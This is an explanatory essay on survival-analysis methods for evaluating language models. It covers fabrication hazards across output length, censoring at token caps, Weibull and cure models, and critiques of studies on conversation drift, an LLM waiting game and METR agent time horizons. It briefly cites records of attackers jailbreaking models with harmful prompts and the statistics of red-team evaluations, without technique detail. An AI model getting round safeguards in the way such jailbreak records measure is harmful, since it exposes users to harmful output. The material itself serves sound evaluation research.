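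Cumulative drift also grows with the number of turns, so long conversations would have more of it even if drift had no effect on failure. If every new message added 0.5, a conversation that failed at turn 2 would total 0.5 and one that lasted eight turns would total 3.5. A Cox model can avoid this problem by comparing conversations at the same turn. But the running total includes the current jump, so the effect of a jump combines the coefficients for both.

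Li and colleagues checked the Cox results with accelerated failure time models, in which a predictor multiplies the time to the event. The factor was about 0.15 for message-to-message drift in GPT-4o and between 1.4 and 2.6 for cumulative drift across models. An accelerated failure time model of this kind uses a single set of predictors for each conversation. If that set includes the total drift over the whole conversation, cumulative drift could appear protective only because longer conversations had more time to drift.

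The accuracy scores give some reason to suspect this. The Brier score is the average squared error of a predicted probability, so predicting 50 percent every time gives 0.25. At round 8, the log-normal version scored 0.000, which would require near-certain, correct predictions for every conversation. This suggests that the predictors contained information about the outcome, or that the scoring treated every conversation as over by then. The Cox models scored about 0.45, worse than predicting 50 percent every time. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to accelerating risk, but a comparison this lopsided is weak evidence for one type of model over another.

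The check is also less independent than it looks. Tests rejected proportional hazards for message-to-message drift (p = 0.032 in the basic Cox model), and Li and colleagues therefore treat the Cox ratios as descriptive averages. They describe the accelerated models as free of that assumption. This is true of the log-normal and log-logistic versions. In the Weibull version, which their tuning selected, the hazard is

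h(t) = (k/λ) × (t/λ)^(k−1),

where the predictors change only λ. The ratio between two conversations is then (λ₂/λ₁)^k at every turn, so their hazards are proportional after all.

The paper also does not explain why it describes its high-risk group as the quarter of conversations with the most cumulative drift when its regressions associate cumulative drift with lower risk. That group had a median of 4.2 rounds before the first wrong answer. The groups may instead be based on each fitted model's predicted risk, since the group medians differ between fitted models.

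Li and colleagues adjusted the Cox model's standard errors for correlation between turns in the same conversation. But up to nine conversations, one per model, share each question, so resampling questions would give more trustworthy confidence intervals.

A predictor can still be useful for warnings even if it does not cause failure. In a test on 140 conversations, an alarm based on the Weibull model went off before the wrong answer in 76 percent of the conversations that failed, and it also went off in 19 percent of those that did not fail. For an alarm based on drift alone, the rates were 62 and 32 percent.

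Evaluators should be just as careful about adjusting for features of the model's own text, such as hedging or the number of claims so far. These features may be early signs of a fabrication or consequences of whatever makes one model riskier than another, so adjusting for them can remove part of the difference the evaluator set out to measure.

### Waiting for a larger reward

Bogdanov and colleagues modelled their 20-step waiting game on the Stanford marshmallow test, in which children could eat one treat now or wait for two. They varied whether agents saw what others did, whether agents had to question themselves before deciding, and what age and level of craving the prompt assigned. The paper reports that 17.6 percent of agents took the small reward early.

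The paper treats claiming the marshmallow early as inconsistency. Doing so was not dishonest, because the rules told agents that they could eat it at any time. An agent that ate early and whose prompt described a child craving sweets may have been playing its part well.

In the logistic regression, child personas had 8.65 times the odds of claiming at each step that adult personas had. If an adult persona had a 1 percent chance of claiming at some step, a child persona would have about an 8 percent chance. Compulsory self-questioning had an odds ratio of 1.10, and hiding other agents' choices made no clear difference (odds ratio 0.99).

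These ratios average over models that behaved quite differently. Some had a low hazard throughout, some claimed mostly in the first few steps, and others had a second rise in hazard near the end. The regression fits the same pattern over time to all eight models and shifts it up or down for each one. Two models could therefore have similar coefficients even if one claims at once and the other only after 15 steps. Separate step effects for each model would fit the curves better.

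Changing the models and prompts can shift a result by more than its stated error bars. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* describes an earlier version of the experiment, with 19,200 runs and the same 64 combinations of conditions. Hiding other agents' choices had an odds ratio of 0.78 in that version. The 95 percent interval, 0.73 to 0.83, excludes the later result. The odds ratio for child personas was 66.3. Agents that can see one another also influence one another, but the later paper's regression has no term for agents in the same group, so an analyst should resample whole groups in that condition.

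The reported median of 17 steps fits neither the agents that claimed early nor the agents as a whole. The paper's tables suggest it is an average of medians across experimental conditions. One table, labelled "means across cells", gives medians of 16.97 and 16.99 steps for the two social settings. The average would be 17 if about 89 percent of conditions had a median recorded as 19, the last step, and agents in the rest usually claimed at once.

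The 17.6 percent figure is probably also an average across conditions, which gives a small condition as much weight as a large one. The paper counts 14,025 early claims in 84,540 runs, so the pooled rate is 16.6 percent.

The same problem is clearer in the earlier version, which gives a median of about 14.8 steps although 75.9 percent of agents waited to the end. Of the 24.1 percent who ever claimed, more than half (12.5 percent of all agents) did so at the first opportunity, so the median claim came at the first step.

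## What can be said about text beyond the cap

A user may request outputs longer than any the evaluator generated. The running example has no data past token 2,000. If censoring is independent, though, the final share of outputs with a fabrication must still lie between 54 and 68 percent, ignoring sampling error.

Extrapolation affects only the 14 percent of outputs still open at token 2,000. If these split between fabrications and clean endings in the ratio of the whole table, 40 to 25, the final share of outputs with a fabrication would be 63 percent. If they followed the pattern of the last stretch, where no output ended cleanly, it would be 68 percent.

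### When no output shows the behaviour

Suppose an evaluator reads 100 outputs up to a cap of 1,000 tokens and finds no fabrication. If a share p of outputs fabricate by that position, the probability of seeing none is (1 − p)^100. That probability drops to 5 percent when p is about 3 percent, so 3 percent is a 95 percent upper bound on the rate. For n independent outputs, the bound is approximately

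3/n.

The bound applies only up to the cap. A model whose fabrications all begin after token 1,200 would pass this test every time. If half of the outputs were capped at 2,000 tokens instead and were also clean, the upper bound would be 3 percent for fabrication by token 1,000 and 6 percent by token 2,000. The 50 shorter outputs cannot lower the 6 percent bound, because all of the risk might come after token 1,000.

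If the hazard of fabrication were constant from token to token, the observed text would also bound the share of outputs containing a fabrication by a given point past the cap. For example, 100 outputs of 1,000 tokens with no fabrications total 100,000 tokens, so the hazard would be at most about 3 per 100,000 tokens. At most 26 percent of outputs would contain a fabrication by token 10,000. If the hazard rises after the cap, the true share could be far higher.

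Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, builds on a 1983 result by Hanley and Lippman-Hand to calculate how strongly a clean result supports a lower harm rate. A clean result on 520 prompts favours a rate of 0.5 percent over 1 percent by a factor of about 14, but 0.05 percent over 0.1 percent by a factor of only 1.3. A longer cap can strengthen the evidence for the lower rate. Raising it from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens would turn rates of 0.05 and 0.1 percent into about 0.5 and 1 percent, if hazards were constant and outputs ran that long, and 520 clean outputs would then be strong evidence for the lower rate.

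### Curves that agree up to the cap

To get an estimate instead of a bound, an evaluator can fit a curve of a fixed mathematical form and extend it. The simplest form has a constant hazard. The Weibull model, which Li and colleagues fitted to conversations, adds a shape parameter k:

S(t) = exp[−(t/s)^k].

The scale s determines how soon fabrications begin. The hazard falls over the course of the output if k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1, and rises if k is above 1. The table shows three such curves for outputs that never end by themselves. All three curves reach 20 percent at token 1,000.

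| Share fabricated by token | k = 0.7 | k = 1 | k = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 13% | 11% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 4,000 | 45% | 59% | 74% |
| 10,000 | 67% | 89% | 99% |

If the true hazard were constant, 100 outputs capped at 1,000 tokens would often be too few to rule out either of the other two curves, but those two differ by about 30 points at token 4,000. Cancer researchers have the same difficulty. *Adaptive spline-based weighting functions for blended survival curve extrapolation* notes that a model may fit the observed follow-up adequately and still imply an implausible long-term tail.

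An evaluator can check an extrapolation method by hiding the later data and trying to predict it. *Extrapolating empirical long-term survival data* (Bakker, Thielen and colleagues, 2023) examined how accurate extrapolation was for patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, when the data were cut off at different points. An evaluator can do the same by applying a lower cap. In the running example, constant hazards fitted to the first 1,000 tokens predict that 40 percent of outputs will fabricate by token 2,000. The estimate from the longer outputs is 54 percent, because the fabrication hazard kept rising. A method that passes this check may still be inaccurate over the next 2,000 tokens.

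### High-risk prompts drop out first

A falling hazard is easy to misread. Suppose 500 outputs come from high-risk prompts, with a constant fabrication hazard of 40 percent per 500 tokens, and another 500 come from low-risk prompts, with a constant hazard of 5 percent. No output ends early.

| Tokens | High-risk outputs at risk | Low-risk outputs at risk | Pooled hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | 500 | 500 | 22.5% |
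| 501–1,000 | 300 | 475 | 18.5% |
| 1,001–1,500 | 180 | 451 | 15.0% |
| 1,501–2,000 | 108 | 429 | 12.0% |

The pooled hazard falls by almost half, although no output becomes less likely to fabricate as it gets longer. High-risk outputs fabricate sooner and leave the at-risk group, so low-risk outputs make up a growing share of it. Even if the hazards of both kinds of output rose by a tenth from each stretch to the next, the pooled hazard would fall from 22.5 to 14.6 percent.

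An evaluator who assumed that the last pooled hazard stayed constant past the cap would predict that 72 percent of outputs fabricate by token 4,000, when the true figure is 66 percent. The error is worse for an individual user. If a high-risk prompt has produced 2,000 tokens without a fabrication, the chance of one in the next 500 tokens is still 40 percent.

In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found this kind of heterogeneity in real data, with repeated attempts in place of tokens. They used records of Pythia language models attempting 128 mathematics problems and of attackers trying to jailbreak several leading models with 159 harmful prompts. For each problem or prompt, the chance that every attempt had failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as a constant success rate implies. The average over all problems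 or prompts usually fell much more slowly, because a few had extremely low success rates.

For example, if success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of problems still unsolved after k attempts would be 1/(k + 1). The pooled hazard of success would be 1/2 at the first attempt, 1/3 at the second and 1/4 at the third, even though each problem's own hazard stayed constant. Llama 3 8B was an exception in the jailbreak data. Attackers succeeded on every prompt within their budget, so no group of very resistant prompts remained to lower the pooled hazard.

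### Ord's half-life for AI agents

Heterogeneity is central to a debate about how AI agents fail on long tasks. METR, a research organisation, estimates how long a human expert needs for each of its test tasks. METR then fits a logistic curve to each agent's results, as its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The 50 percent horizon is the task length at which the curve gives an even chance of success.

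Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, argued that a constant hazard per minute of human time explained the results about as well. Each agent would then have a half-life, like a radioactive isotope, and doubling the length of a task would square the probability of success. The horizon for a success probability p would be

ln(p)/ln(0.5)

times the 50 percent horizon. That is about a third for 80 percent success and a seventieth for 99 percent. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 59 minutes at 50 percent and 15 minutes at 80 percent, a ratio of about a quarter.

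Hamilton (2026) fitted Weibull curves to METR's data and found the shape parameter k to be below 1 for every model, which means the hazard falls as a task goes on. The value was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for humans. In February 2026 Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and dropped the assumption of a constant hazard. The change matters most for work that must be reliable. For an agent with a 50 percent horizon of one hour, a constant hazard implies a 99 percent horizon of 52 seconds, while a Weibull curve with k at 0.6 implies 3 seconds.

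The data did not settle which curve to use. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven AI models and METR's logistic curve fitted better for seven others. According to Ord, the Weibull curve's 99 percent horizon was only a twentieth as long as the logistic curve's. Jonas Moss found a similar problem with forecasts of future progress in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, where four reasonable models fitted METR's past results equally well but disagreed strongly about the future.

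Ord had also noted, in a footnote to a 2025 paper, that mixing easier and harder tasks could make the overall hazard appear to fall even if it was constant within every task.

### Zhao's proof

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, turned that footnote into a proof. In Zhao's model, an agent completes a task that takes a human t minutes with probability

p = exp[−Z × (t/s)^k].

Z is the difficulty of the task, which varies between tasks but does not depend on t. The shape k describes the hazard within a task. METR's curves show only the average of p over tasks of each length. If that average follows a Weibull curve with a shape of 0.6, any k of 0.6 or more can produce exactly the same curve, given the right spread of difficulties, so the hazard within each task could be falling, constant or rising. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazards and mixed difficulties, the fitted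 shape was 0.53, lower than Hamilton's estimates for the best models.

METR's logistic curves have the same limitation. In Zhao's model, their slope gives only the lowest possible value of k, which is 1 when the 80 percent horizon is a quarter of the 50 percent horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio is almost exactly a quarter, so its hazard within a task would be roughly constant or rising.

### Running the same task twice

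Two runs of the same task share its difficulty, so they contain information that single runs lack. If the runs are otherwise independent, the chance that both succeed is p², which equals

exp[−Z × (2^(1/k) × t/s)^k].

Averaged over tasks, the probability that two runs both succeed therefore equals the probability that a single run succeeds on tasks 2^(1/k) times as long. This factor is 2 if the hazard is constant (k = 1), 3.2 if k is 0.6 and 1.4 if k is 2. An evaluator can measure the factor from the two success curves and use it to calculate k.

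The same relationship holds in the example of high-risk and low-risk prompts. With two outputs per prompt, both would be clean at token 1,000 for 47 percent of prompts. Because each prompt's hazard is constant, the share of single outputs still clean at token 2,000 is also 47 percent. Pairs of outputs capped at 1,000 tokens can thus predict the share of single outputs still clean at token 2,000, and groups of four can predict the share at token 4,000. The prediction fails if the hazards change after the cap.

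Zhao applied the method to two releases of METR's data and found no clear evidence that the hazard falls within tasks. Some results suggested that it rises for the most capable agents. When Zhao used only pairs of runs launched at different times, the 95 percent interval for k was entirely above 1 for all five of these agents in the older release and three of five in the newer one. Using different launch times helps because a temporary server fault, for example, can make simultaneous runs fail together and push the estimate of k too high. The evidence for a rise is still fragile, because when Zhao kept only tasks that humans had been timed on, none of the ten most capable agents in the newer release had an interval entirely above 1.

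### Early steps inside a longer task

Even a precise estimate of k describes the hazard within a task only if the first ten minutes of an hour-long task are as hard as a ten-minute task. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption. METR's data can rarely test it, because each task has one length and the data record only whether the run succeeded. As long as success falls with length, a single survival curve can fit all the results, whatever happened in the early steps.

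Zhao therefore ran four preregistered experiments on arithmetic problems. The model received a starting number and two lists of coefficients, and had to calculate

x_k = a_k × x_(k−1) + b_k

at each step. The longer version of a problem began with exactly the same steps as the shorter one. Each experiment used 100 new problems and eight runs per problem at each length.

| Experiment | Model | Steps in the two versions | Drop in accuracy on the shared steps |
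|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 15.5 points |
| Replication, two sampling settings | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 14.0 and 12.8 points |
| Separating the causes | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 9.5 points |
| Another model family | gpt-oss-20b | 48 and 96 | 31.5 points |

In the pilot, 697 of 800 runs got the first 24 steps right when the problem ended there, and 573 of 800 did when it continued past them. For Qwen3-8B, most of the drop came from the longer lists in the prompt, which added only 144 tokens. With the lists held fixed, requesting more steps made little difference to Qwen3-8B's accuracy but lowered gpt-oss-20b's by 11 points. That comparison also removed a sentence from the instructions, so the request may not account for the whole 11 points.

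Zhao also compared the two halves of the same 48-step runs, which requires no prefix assumption. If a problem's average hazard does not rise, the chance of getting all 48 steps right is at least the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. In the pilot, the chance of getting all 48 right was below that square by 50 percentage points on average, so the hazard was higher in the second half for at least some problems.

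The experiments cover two open models and one kind of arithmetic. They show that the prefix assumption can fail, but not that it fails on METR's tasks.

### From tasks to text

A length cap hidden from the model does not affect the text before it, so it does not violate the prefix assumption. The assumption can fail if the evaluator requests different lengths. For example, GPT-4o's short and long biographies differed from the beginning. It can also fail if the model is given its budget. The feature described in Anthropic's *Task budgets* shows Claude a running countdown of tokens, which Claude uses to prioritise its work, so even its early text may depend on the limit.

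An evaluator of text can also record where the first fabrication began, while METR's curves use only the final result of each run. A fault can begin long before the run visibly fails. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a Claude model trace 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems back to their original faults. The median fault occurred 18 percent of the way through the run, and the median gap between the fault and the visible failure was 67 percent of the run. The sample contains only failed runs, so these figures do not give a hazard rate.

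Heterogeneity affects text as much as tasks. A fall in the pooled fabrication hazard may mean that outputs are getting safer or that the risky prompts have dropped out. The distinction does not matter for estimating the share of fabrications within the cap for the same mix of prompts, but it does matter for a different mix, a single prompt, or any prediction past the cap.

Sampling several outputs per prompt helps to separate the explanations, but it shows only differences between prompts. A model may commit to a risky plan in one output and not in the next output from the same prompt. Zhao's formula also leaves out clean endings, which would have to be modeled separately.

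### Outputs that would never fabricate

In an extreme form of heterogeneity, some outputs would never fabricate, however long they ran. Medical statisticians use cure models for patients who will never relapse. Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness*, write the survival curve as

S(t) = (1 − p) + p × S_u(t),

where 1 − p is the share of cases that will never have the event and S_u is the survival curve for the rest. An output that ended cleanly does not need a cure model, because its outcome is known. The model is useful for outputs still open at the cap, or for conversations in which a user could keep pressing.

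In the next table, outputs that can fabricate have a constant hazard, and 20 percent of all outputs fabricate by token 1,000.

| Share that would never fabricate | Fabricated by 500 | By 1,000 | By 5,000 | By 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11% | 20% | 67% | 89% |
| 50% | 11% | 20% | 46% | 50% |
| 75% | 14% | 20% | 25% | 25% |

With a cap of 1,000 tokens, an evaluator could not tell a model that fabricates in nearly every long output from one that leaves half of them free of fabrication. According to *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* (2026), a reliable estimate requires follow-up to last until S_u is close to zero. If the cap comes earlier, an output that is clean at the cap may be one that would have contained a fabrication later or one that never would.

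Mudunkotuwa and colleagues illustrate the condition with 261 leukaemia patients followed for up to 7.3 years in a trial. The last relapse, death or treatment failure came at 4.6 years, and the curve then stayed flat at 33 percent. A cure model gave 32 percent. When they cut the data off at one year, the curve was still falling.

Under one test in the tutorial, a cure model is acceptable if the estimated cured share is above 2.5 percent and S_u/S is below 0.05 at the end of follow-up. When 50 percent would never fabricate, the true ratio in the table is 0.75 at token 1,000 and does not fall below 0.05 until about token 7,200. The evaluator must estimate this ratio from the same limited data, so the test can mislead. Using data from 48 transplant patients, Mudunkotuwa and colleagues found support for a cure model when they cut off follow-up at one year, but not when they used the full 1.6 years.

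*Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction* (2024) warns that judging a plateau by eye can lead analysts to overestimate the cured share. In text, loops can also produce a false plateau. An evaluator who sees a plateau should therefore read the outputs that form it and, if the model is still available, continue a random sample of them past the cap.
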